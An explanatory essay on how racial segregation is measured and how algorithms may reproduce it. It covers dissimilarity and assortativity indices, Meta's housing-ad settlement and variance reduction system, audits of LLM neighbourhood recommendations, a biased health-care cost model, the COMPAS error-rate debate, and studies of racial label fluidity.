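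Suppose a city has two tracts. The first holds 80 percent of the white residents and 20 percent of the Black residents, and the second holds 20 percent of the white residents and 80 percent of the Black residents. The two shares differ by 0.6 in each tract, so the dissimilarity index is D = ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Sixty percent of one group would have to change tracts for the two distributions to match. If that many white residents moved from the first tract to the second, white residents would also be split 20 to 80.

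The sociologists John Logan and Brian Stults used the 2020 census to calculate an average dissimilarity index (D) of about 0.55 between Black and white residents of American metropolitan areas, down from about 0.73 in 1980. D was still above 0.7 in the Milwaukee, Detroit, Chicago and New York areas. At the recent pace of decline, the average would take decades to reach 0.3, which researchers usually consider low.

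Critics of D mostly object that it is "aspatial", meaning that it ignores where the tracts lie. A city with all its Black tracts clustered together scores the same as a city with those tracts scattered among white ones. D also depends on where the tract boundaries are drawn. If officials merged the two tracts in the example, D would fall from 0.6 to 0 although nobody had moved.

D can also be high by chance when a group is small. If ten Black households picked their homes at random in a city of 100 tracts with equal white populations, at least 90 tracts would have no Black household and D would be at least 0.9. The basic formula handles only two groups at a time, although statisticians have extended it to more.

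Benthall and Haynes object that the dissimilarity index (D) can't be calculated until someone has assigned every resident to a racial category. Any errors in those labels therefore carry over into the index. D also doesn't show why people live apart, so a high value alone is not evidence of sorting.

### The assortativity coefficient

People can live on the same street and still have separate friends. For networks, the usual measure is the assortativity coefficient, r, which the physicist Mark Newman introduced in the early 2000s. It compares the share of ties that stay within a group with the share that would do so if people formed ties at random:

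r = (observed share within groups − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

The expected share is the sum of the squares of each group's share of all the ends of ties. For two groups of equal size with equally many ties, this is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If 80 percent of ties stay within groups, r = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means no ties cross between groups, and 0 means race makes no difference to who knows whom.

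The correction for chance matters when one group is small. Suppose a minority accounts for 10 percent of the ends of ties and the majority for 90 percent, and that 90 percent of all ties stay within groups. Random ties would put a share of 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 within groups, so r is only 0.44, although this network sounds more separate than the first. The single figure also does not show a large difference between the groups. Half of the minority's ties lead to the majority, while about one in eighteen of the majority's ties leads to the minority.

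Like D, r measures separation but not its cause. People make friends at school, at work and next door, so a network can have a high r because its members prefer their own group or because segregated housing gives them few chances to meet people from other groups.

### Skewed delivery of advertisements

Automated systems can add to separation in space and in social networks by influencing which homes and jobs people hear about. Facebook's affinity categories let advertisers exclude people by race. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when an advertiser excludes nobody.

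An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but the platform decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. The platform auctions each advertising space on a user's screen. It considers the bids along with its estimates of how likely the user is to respond and how relevant each advertisement is, so the highest bidder doesn't always win. Two advertisements with the same budget and target audience can therefore reach different people.

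Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers used location to infer it. They used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to select about 900,000 white voters from the media markets around Raleigh and Wilmington and about 892,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other markets. When Facebook reported that someone near Raleigh had seen an advertisement, they counted that person as white. This method does not work for the roughly 10 percent of deliveries that went to places outside the chosen markets.

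The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different images for each, to this audience at the same time and with the same budget. The people reached by the advertisements for lumber jobs were 72 percent white and 90 percent male. Those reached by the taxi driver advertisements were 75 percent Black, and those reached by the janitor advertisements were over 75 percent Black. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, since every advertisement faced the same competitors for the same users.

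For housing, the researchers ran each advertisement twice, swapping the regions from which they drew Black and white users so that they would not mistake regional demand for cheap houses for a racial difference. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27 percent for luxury rentals to 49 percent for cheap houses for sale. A comparison advertisement that linked to Google reached an audience with about as high a share of Black users as the luxury rentals did. The results show that the content of a housing advertisement changes the racial makeup of its audience, but they do not fit a simple pattern in which Black users see only the worst housing.

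A further test, on gender, suggests how this happens. The researchers took images stereotypically aimed at men or women and made them almost completely transparent, so that users saw a white square. The advertisements with the "male" images still reached more men. Users could not have been responding to the images, so the platform had probably classified them automatically and predicted who would be interested.

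These were field experiments on a platform with real users, which makes them strong evidence that the delivery system caused the skew. But the researchers tested only their own advertisements and say they cannot generalize to all housing or job advertisements. They also measured who saw an advertisement, and nobody knows whether any of those people moved house or changed jobs as a result.

Ali and colleagues do not call every skew wrong; a country music advertisement that reaches mostly white listeners, for example, does little harm. In *Algorithmic discrimination*, Bui, McIlwain and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the industry designs targeted advertising to discriminate, by finding past racial patterns and using them to choose who sees which advertisements. The lumber and taxi results fit that description of the mechanism. They do not establish that anyone at Facebook wanted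 a racial pattern, but the cycle can occur without that intent.

### The settlement with Meta

The U.S. government opened a housing discrimination complaint against Facebook in 2018. It sued the company, by then called Meta, in June 2022 and settled the case at once. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054 and to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to bring the audience that sees a housing advertisement closer to the audience eligible to see it.

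"Variance" here means half the sum, over racial groups, of the absolute difference between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the actual audience, with users weighted by how many advertisements they see. It uses the formula for D, with racial groups in place of tracts and two audiences in place of two races, rather than the usual statistical definition. If the eligible audience is half Black and half white but 60 percent of the showings go to white users, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, and a tenth of the showings would have to go to Black users instead for the two audiences to match.

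Meta does not ask users for their race. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) explains that the system estimates race from surnames and locations with BISG and adds random noise to protect privacy. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares the two audiences and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to close the gap. The part that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of each user but no racial label. It could shift an audience's racial makeup only if that summary carried some information related to race.

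The targets appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023). By the end of that year, 81 percent of the larger housing advertisements had to have a variance by estimated race of 10 percent or less, and Meta met this target. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports a figure of 85.5 percent for May to August 2024. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer that Meta proposed and pays, worked from totals that Meta supplied. Using artificial data, it also found that the results were sensitive to the probability cutoff for assigning a user to a race. Meta sets this cutoff at 50 percent, a form of the thresholding that distorted the gaps in mortgage data.

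*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) was the first fully independent test of Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. The researchers ran pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The advertisements were really for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services, because Meta can reject a housing advertisement that lacks the label. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. In 15 of those pairs, the system brought it below 5 percent.

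The result looks like a clear success, but the measurement has one weakness. Outsiders cannot see the makeup of the eligible audience, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system switched on. Their test therefore shows that the system makes audiences more alike, but it would miss an error that skewed all of those audiences in the same direction.

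Across all 36 pairs, 18 of them on gender, advertisements reached 9.8 percent fewer people with Meta's system switched on, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12 percent. Some of the equality may therefore have come from showing the advertisement less often to the group that had seen it more. When the researchers split an advertiser's budget between groups instead, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

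Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's definition of success. It counts showings instead of people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by sex. It also counts every advertisement equally, whatever its size. Using public data on political advertisements, they calculated that if Meta left out the largest 19 percent of advertisements, as the 81 percent target would allow, 79 percent of all showings would go uncorrected. They present no evidence that Meta does this.

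Meta extended the system to American job and credit advertisements in October 2023, which the settlement did not require. The extension seems to have had little effect. When a hair product advertisement was labelled as housing, its audience was 43 to 44 percent Black. The same advertisement's audience was 55 to 60 percent Black when it was labelled as a job or credit offer, and 60 to 65 percent Black when it had no label. The comparison rests on one advertisement with three repetitions, but the difference is large and suggests that the binding targets mattered more than the technology.

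The court's oversight of the agreement was set to end on June 27, 2026. In 2026 the housing department also proposed to withdraw its rule on disparate impact, the doctrine under which a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more, even if it never mentions race. The doctrine suits delivery systems well because it can apply even when no employee chose an audience by race. The Supreme Court accepted it for housing cases in 2015, so withdrawing the rule would weaken the doctrine without abolishing it.

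### Neighbourhood recommendations by language models

People looking for a home can now ask a chatbot where to live, and the property site Zillow works inside ChatGPT. A chatbot used this way acts like an estate agent, so researchers can test it the way fair housing groups test agents. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2024. The model tended to recommend areas to Black and white users where their own race was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities.

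In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) extended the test to seven models in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The four researchers work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, whose lawsuit led Facebook to restrict the targeting of housing advertisements in 2019. They asked each model to recommend five zip codes for a buyer, whom they described as Black, Hispanic or white, or without mentioning race. Some prompts gave no other details, others added a preference, such as a short commute or a safe area for a family, and a third set also told the model to work out the buyer's priorities first. For each combination, the researchers checked whether the model recommended a zip code more often when more of its residents shared the buyer's race.

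When the prompt gave only the buyer's race, usually just one of the seven models steered Black buyers significantly in Chicago, Houston and New York, though more did in Los Angeles. More models usually steered when the prompt also included a preference. The clearest case was in Chicago, where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black buyers who wanted a home for a family to mostly Black and often poor zip codes on the South Side. They sent white buyers, Hispanic buyers and buyers of unstated race with the same request mainly to the better-off North Side.

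In Houston, by contrast, when the prompt included a preference, models stopped steering Black buyers towards Black areas or steered them away, and they often steered Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas. Telling the model to infer the buyer's priorities first often weakened the steering of Black buyers but sometimes strengthened it for white buyers. An auditor who tested only Houston would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who tested only Chicago.

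The results for white buyers are hard to interpret because Samad and colleagues calculated each correlation separately, so a model that sent everybody to white districts would count as steering white buyers. This could happen in practice, since Liu and colleagues had found that GPT-4's recommendations to buyers of unstated race closely resembled those for white buyers. The Chicago comparison avoids this problem because it is between the Black buyer's recommendations and those for other buyers with the same request.

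Because only the prompt changed, this is experimental evidence about the models, but it is weaker evidence about the housing market. The researchers stated the buyer's race, which few real users do, switched off internet access, and tested older versions of the models. No buyers took part, so it is unknown whether people follow such advice. The mechanism is still plausible, because a model trained on text about a segregated city learns which people live where.

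### Link recommendation

Social networks also suggest people to each other, usually based on shared friends. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses simulations to examine how these suggestions change a network over time and whether they leave minorities more isolated. A system trained to predict which ties people will form may learn their existing tendency to befriend their own group and then strengthen it.

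Suggesting friends of friends can either reduce or increase separation between groups. In the earlier network of two equal groups, 80 percent of ties are inside groups and r = 0.6. If ties are otherwise random and the platform suggests a random friend of a friend, the chance that this person belongs to the user's own group is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is lower than 80 percent, so the network would become less separate if people accepted every suggestion. But if they were twice as likely to accept a suggested person from their own group, 81 percent of the new ties would be inside groups and separation would rise slightly.

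Ranking suggestions by shared friends makes a larger difference. In the same network, two people from the same group share on average 17 friends for every 8 shared by two people from different groups. A platform that suggests only the people with the most shared friends would therefore suggest mostly members of the user's own group, and almost nobody else in a large network where everyone has many friends. Whether link recommendation separates people thus depends on how the platform ranks its suggestions and which ones people accept. Researchers running a simulation have to assume which suggestions people accept, and only data from real users can show this.

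## How sorted groups receive unequal allocations

Sorted groups can receive unequal treatment from a hospital, court or lender for several reasons. The inequality may exist before the decision, because one group has had worse schools or jobs. It may come from data that record the same behaviour differently in different groups, from a model that makes more mistakes about one group, or from developers who train a model to predict the wrong thing. The gap in approval rates can look the same in each case, but each needs a different remedy.

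### Unequal opportunity before the decision

Chetty and colleagues' mobility study is the main evidence for inequality that exists before any decision. They linked census forms to tax returns for about 20 million people born between 1978 and 1983 and compared their adult incomes with their parents' incomes. Among children born into the poorest fifth of families, 10.6 percent of white children and 2.5 percent of Black children reached the richest fifth. Black children born into the richest fifth fell to the poorest fifth almost as often as they stayed in the richest.

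Black men earned much less than white men whose parents had the same income, and they were less likely to have a job. Black women earned about as much as white women whose parents had the same income. Brothers and sisters grow up with the same parents on the same streets, and often attend the same schools, so an explanation based on family wealth or bad schools would have to account for why sisters do not show the same gap. The pattern suggests a cause that affects men in particular, such as how employers and the police treat them, but the study does not establish what that cause is.

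Black boys grew up to earn less than white boys with equally rich parents in 99 percent of census tracts, but the gap was smaller in places with little poverty, less racial bias among white residents and many Black fathers at home. Black boys who moved to such places did better the earlier they moved. Fewer than 5 percent of Black children grow up in these places, so segregation keeps most Black boys out of the neighbourhoods where the gap is smallest.

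A lender therefore faces an income gap that it did not create. If Black men earn less, fewer of them can afford a given loan, and even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve fewer of them. The model would still satisfy equality of opportunity, because it would approve everyone who would repay. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, criticise equality of opportunity for this reason. In their example, employers refuse to hire people with disabilities, who then find it harder to repay a loan, and the criterion does not account for the employers' discrimination.

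### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited one of the most widely used tools. They had data that auditors of commercial software rarely get: the software's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

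The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, classified by self-reported race. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

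Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were generally sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The developers had trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did that about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care over the next year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, although they had more emergency visits and dialysis.

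Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the cost gap. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, and some Black patients distrust doctors for historical reasons. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently. In a randomized trial that the audit cites, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

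### Changing the target

The audit's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the next pair were equally ill. They used the patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no hospital knows in advance.

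They got a more realistic estimate by training three new models, again without race, and changing only what each one predicted. The table shows the results for the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores.

| What the model predicted | Black share of those patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
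| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7 percent. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. The new share may still be too low, because a condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

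Doctors saw each patient's records as well as the score, but their review corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 percent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. They tested this on the company's data and were still working towards a version for hospitals when the audit came out, so the 84 percent does not measure any change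 in the care patients received.

### The COMPAS error rates

In the health programme, a high score brought help. In a criminal court, it can mean detention before trial or a harsher sentence, so a mistaken high score does harm. ProPublica treated every Broward defendant with a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk" and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. With the sheriff's racial labels, its counts give these rates:

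| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate, p) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend but had a higher-risk score (false positive rate, FPR) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended but had a low-risk score (false negative rate, FNR) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and reoffended (positive predictive value, PPV) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

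ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, responded by citing the positive predictive value, which was similar for both groups. In each group, roughly six in ten people with a higher-risk score reoffended. This similarity is called predictive parity.

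ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and the same later outcome. The higher scores may reflect bias, but they may also reflect answers that did predict arrest, since COMPAS draws on more than 130 questions and ProPublica could adjust for only a few factors. ProPublica's results give some support to the second explanation, because Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants within every risk category.

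### Why unequal base rates force unequal errors

Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures they relied on are linked by an equation that holds within each group:

FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR)

The equation can be derived by counting people. Reoffenders with a higher-risk score make up a share p(1−FNR) of the whole group. For each of them, there are (1−PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders with such a score, so multiplying the two expressions gives the share of the group that the tool wrongly flagged. Dividing by 1−p, the share of the group that did not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

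If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 50 in group 0 and 25 in group 1 will reoffend. In both groups, a tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags are reoffenders. It therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group 0 who will not reoffend (40 percent), but 10 of the 75 in group 1 (about 13 percent).

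- In group 0, the tool flags 50 people, of whom 30 will reoffend and 20 will not. The false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent.
- In group 1, it flags 25 people, of whom 15 will reoffend and 10 will not. The false positive rate is 10 out of 75, or 13 percent.

To raise the false positive rate in group 1 to 40 percent, the tool would have to flag another 20 people who will not reoffend. Only 15 of the 45 people flagged in group 1 would then reoffend, or 33 percent, compared with 60 percent in group 0. A judge who knew this would have reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for average risk scores at about the same time.

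The equation can also be used to estimate how much the difference in base rates contributed to the gap in false positive rates in Broward. If white defendants had the Black base rate but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would rise from 23 to 38 percent. The reverse substitution lowers the Black rate from 45 to 27 percent. By this estimate, the difference in base rates accounts for around 70 to 80 percent of the gap. The estimate is only approximate, because a change in the base rate would normally change the PPV and FNR too.

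The base rates in ProPublica's COMPAS data are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept people in its two-year dataset if it could observe them for two years or if they had reoffended. People who entered late in the period therefore counted only if they reoffended, which added 998 reoffenders, 40 percent more than there should have been. Without them, the two-year rate for all defendants falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive rate does not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate changes little. ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction, but researchers who took base rates from its file used inflated figures.

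Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates affect sentences. If a court gives two months to everyone with a low-risk score and twelve months to everyone with a higher-risk score, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is ten months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, this is 10 × 0.21, or about two months longer for the Black defendants. This happens even though the scores predict reoffending about equally well for both groups. Such predictive parity is a reasonable requirement for a score, but the court is still responsible for how it uses the score. If a high score led only to drug treatment or help finding a job, the same gap in errors might do Black defendants more good than harm.

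### Arrests as a measure of crime

ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests and charges, since nobody has a list of all the crimes people commit. Suppose 40 out of 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime, but police arrest 30 of the 40 in one group and 20 of the 40 in the other. The recorded base rates are 30 and 20 percent, although the groups behaved identically. A tool that predicts arrests well will rate the first group as riskier, and it will pass a check for predictive parity because the check uses the same arrest records.

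The problem resembles the one in the health audit, where the software predicted costs well and illness badly. Obermeyer and colleagues also make this comparison, noting that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. But they could check costs against the blood tests and diagnoses in hospital records. The Broward files have no comparable record of crimes that did not lead to an arrest, so they cannot show how much of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing.

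Benthall and Haynes argue that racial bias is far more likely to come from the people who produce and interpret data than from an algorithmic model. The evidence here mostly supports them, if choosing a model's target counts as a human judgement. The health software worked as its developers intended, and the harm came from their decision to use costs as a measure of need.

### Lending, hiring and tenant screening

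Lenders, employers and landlords rarely let outsiders examine their software, so much of what is known about these systems comes from legal disputes. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 American legal actions. Rental applicants in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening program disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers, and the company settled. Mortgage applicants accused Navy Federal Credit Union of refusing them loans or offering worse terms because of race. A case against Workday, whose software screens job applications, was still pending in May 2025.

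These are allegations, which a settlement usually leaves unproved, and they concern different kinds of failure. The complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid alleged that its facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and was especially likely to do so if they were Black, Latino, Asian or female. In the case against the insurer Allstate, applicants objected to the use of credit scores to set premiums. Even when those scores are accurate, they can carry an older inequality into the price of insurance.

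Even with full data, it can be hard to tell whether a disparity is real. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is less than 80 percent of another group's. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is exactly 80 percent and the employer passes. If it interviews three Black applicants instead of four, the ratio drops to 60 percent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends replacing such fixed cutoffs with statistical tests that account for group size. For very small groups, the data may be too limited to reveal a disparity of any plausible size.

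Mortgage lending offers a more direct way to find out what a model contributes to racial gaps in approval. Several models can predict about equally well but approve different people. If one of them produces a smaller racial gap, the lender could have avoided part of the gap without losing accuracy. American lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory algorithm. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) argue that lenders looking for one should compare entirely different types of model instead of only adjusting the settings of a single model.

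They also report an earlier test of a training method called distribution matching on models for approving and pricing mortgages. It reduced racial disparities in approval by 13 percent and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20 percent, without making the system less accurate. An approval gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to 8.7. The savings are substantial, but most of the approval gap remained, which suggests that much of it was in the data before anyone chose a model, though a better method might remove more. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns for such searches, so an independent replication would be valuable.

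The public mortgage records that Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues use in their 2025 study show whether a lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. A model that is accurate on these records has learned to imitate past lenders. If those lenders turned down creditworthy Black applicants, those refusals count as correct answers when the model's accuracy is measured.

### Disparities that a model creates and those it passes on

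Disparities that would remain even if a model predicted the right outcome perfectly can be treated as passed on by the model, and the rest as created by it. For a loan, the right outcome is presumably repayment, so a gap that comes from lower earnings is passed on, while the lender is responsible for any part of the gap that a better model could remove. In the Rite Aid case, a perfect system would have made no false matches, so the system created any racial gap in them.

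The health audit shows why the outcome has to come first. Black patients were sicker than white patients, with 1.9 active chronic conditions on average against 1.2, so a programme for the sickest people should have selected more of them than it did. They made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those the original software selected automatically, so an auditor who checked only demographic parity would have wrongly concluded that the software favoured them.

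A more refined test would have missed the problem too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a method that compares people with the same task-relevant characteristics and checks whether their ranking still depends on a protected attribute such as race. It works well for finding a model that penalises race directly or through irrelevant proxies. But the health software gave two patients with identical claims records the same score whatever their race. If the auditor accepted everything in those records as relevant, including past costs, the test would find no bias.

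Obermeyer and colleagues could settle the question for the hospital by comparing scores with illness, but a court cannot compare COMPAS scores with actual crime in the same way. If COMPAS should predict arrest, most of the gap in false positives follows from the recorded base rates. If it should predict crime, some unknown part of the gap may come from how police decide whom to arrest.

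## How unequal outcomes feed back into racial categories

Unequal outcomes could sustain racial categories in two ways. First, they could change the label that other people give someone. For example, interviewers might more often record a man as Black after he has been to prison. This would lead directly from disparity back to ascription. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from one American survey, and sociologists disagree about how to interpret it. Second, unequal outcomes could change what people take a label to mean. A doctor who finds lower average lung volumes in Black patients might conclude that Black people naturally have smaller lungs. This conclusion is reification, the last step of the cycle.

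### Interviewers' labels over two decades

*Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) tests whether a person's recorded race changes with social position. It uses interviewers' racial classifications from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began in 1979 with 12,686 Americans aged 14 to 22. In 17 rounds up to 1998, interviewers recorded each respondent's race as black, white or other at the end of the interview, after hearing about the person's work, income and family.

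About 20 percent of respondents received a different racial label at least once, and 6 percent of labels differed from the one in the previous round. Interviewers also recorded sex, which changed in only 0.27 percent of cases, so clerical errors probably do not explain all the changes in race. The table shows the percentage of people who received each label next.

| Label in the previous round | White | Black | Other |
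|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95.8 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Black | 1.3 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| Other | 45.1 | 2.3 | 52.6 |

In the underlying counts, 84 percent of the changes were between white and "other," and only about 12 percent were between white and Black.

Saperstein and Penner then tested whether hardship predicted the next racial label among people with the same previous label. Their models controlled for age, birthplace, Hispanic origin and the interviewer's own race, among other things. People who had ever been interviewed in jail or prison had 38 percent higher odds of being labeled Black and 28 percent lower odds of being labeled white. Long-term unemployment and poverty had effects of similar size. The changes in probability were small, because most people's labels were already close to certain. In simpler models, past unemployment lowered the chance of a white label by 2.7 percentage points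 and raised the chance of a Black label by half a point.

Even small changes in how people are racially classified could matter if they all run in the same direction. If interviewers and officials tend to count people who succeed as white and people who fail as Black, the gap between the two groups' averages persists however much individuals rise and fall. Saperstein and Penner conclude that racial inequality becomes more entrenched as race becomes more fluid for individuals.

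### Could random error produce the same result?

Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon objected that random mistakes in recording race could produce the whole pattern. Gullickson built a simulation in *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error* to see how such mistakes could do this. His results partly support the critics, although he has written with Saperstein and discloses that he is a friend of both her and Penner.

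His simulated population has 9,000 people in an advantaged group, of whom 10 percent are unemployed, and 1,000 in a disadvantaged group, of whom 20 percent are unemployed. Nobody changes group. He then gives a random 1 percent of people the wrong label at each of two dates and runs a model like Saperstein and Penner's. The model's average estimate is that unemployment raises the odds of a "disadvantaged" label by about half.

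The people whose labels seem to change are a nearly random sample of everyone, so about 11 percent of them are unemployed, whichever label they started with. That is slightly higher than the 10 percent rate among people who keep the advantaged label, and much lower than the 20 percent rate among people who keep the disadvantaged label. When the model compares these groups, unemployment therefore appears to push people into the disadvantaged group, although nobody has moved.

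A fixed-effects model avoids this problem because it compares people only with themselves at other times. In Gullickson's simulation, its average estimate was almost exactly zero, which was the true value.

Saperstein and Penner (2016) answered with two tests in *Still Searching for a True Race?*. The first removed one-off changes, or "blips", in which a label differs from the two before it and the two after it, and those four agree. Blips made up 22 percent of all changes. Without them, the effects on the white label were slightly larger. Some effects on the Black label grew and others shrank, and those of prison and welfare were no longer statistically significant. The test removes isolated slips, but not repeated disagreement between interviewers about the same person.

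Saperstein and Penner's second test corrected a flaw in their critics' simulation. Kramer and colleagues had added random errors only to the earlier measure of race, although the later one must contain errors too. Saperstein and Penner ran the simulation a thousand times with errors in both measures, adding enough to reproduce all the observed changes. The table gives the results for interviewers' labels in log odds, where 0 means no effect.

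| Hardship | Black label, real data | Black label, error alone | White label, real data | White label, error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.29 | −0.26 |
| Poverty | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Prison | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| Welfare | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

In the simulation, error alone produced nearly nine tenths of the effects of unemployment and poverty on the white label, though Saperstein and Penner stress that it rarely matched the full effects. For the Black label, it matched or exceeded the real effects more than half the time. The simulation treats every change of label as a mistake, so it shows the most that error could explain, and the part that must have another cause is very small.

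The test supports them better on how respondents described themselves in 1979 and 2002. Simulated error on both sides produced only about half the observed effect of unemployment on calling oneself Black, and it matched the full effect in 2 percent of runs. But between those years the survey had replaced a list of 28 origins with a short list of races and a separate question about Hispanic origin. The critics argue that this change could have introduced non-random errors.

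The fixed-effects results in the same reply are more informative, and they show only weak effects on interviewers' labels. The effect of unemployment on being labeled white shrinks from 2.7 percentage points to 0.2, and that of prison from 4.3 to 0.8. Neither of the smaller estimates is statistically significant. Poverty no longer lowers the chance of being labeled white. Unemployment still has a small effect on being labeled Black, at 0.2 points. The clearest remaining effect is that people were 4.7 points less likely to call themselves white after prison.

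Saperstein and Penner reply that these models have little statistical power, and that 28 of the 32 estimates for unemployment point in the expected direction. But the estimates come from overlapping subgroups of the same people, so they provide much weaker evidence than 32 independent estimates would.

### Whose label changes

Richard Alba, Noura Insolera and Scarlett Lindeman raised a different objection. They found that the changes were mostly among Hispanic and mixed-race people, and that "Non-Hispanic whites and blacks exhibit very little fluidity", as summarised in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology*.

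Saperstein and Penner's own figures support the point about Hispanic people. Of the respondents who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, 87 percent received at least one racial label that differed from their usual one, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. Hispanic respondents were about a sixth of the sample but about two thirds of the people with such labels. Interviewers had no Hispanic category, so they switched many of these people between "white" and "other".

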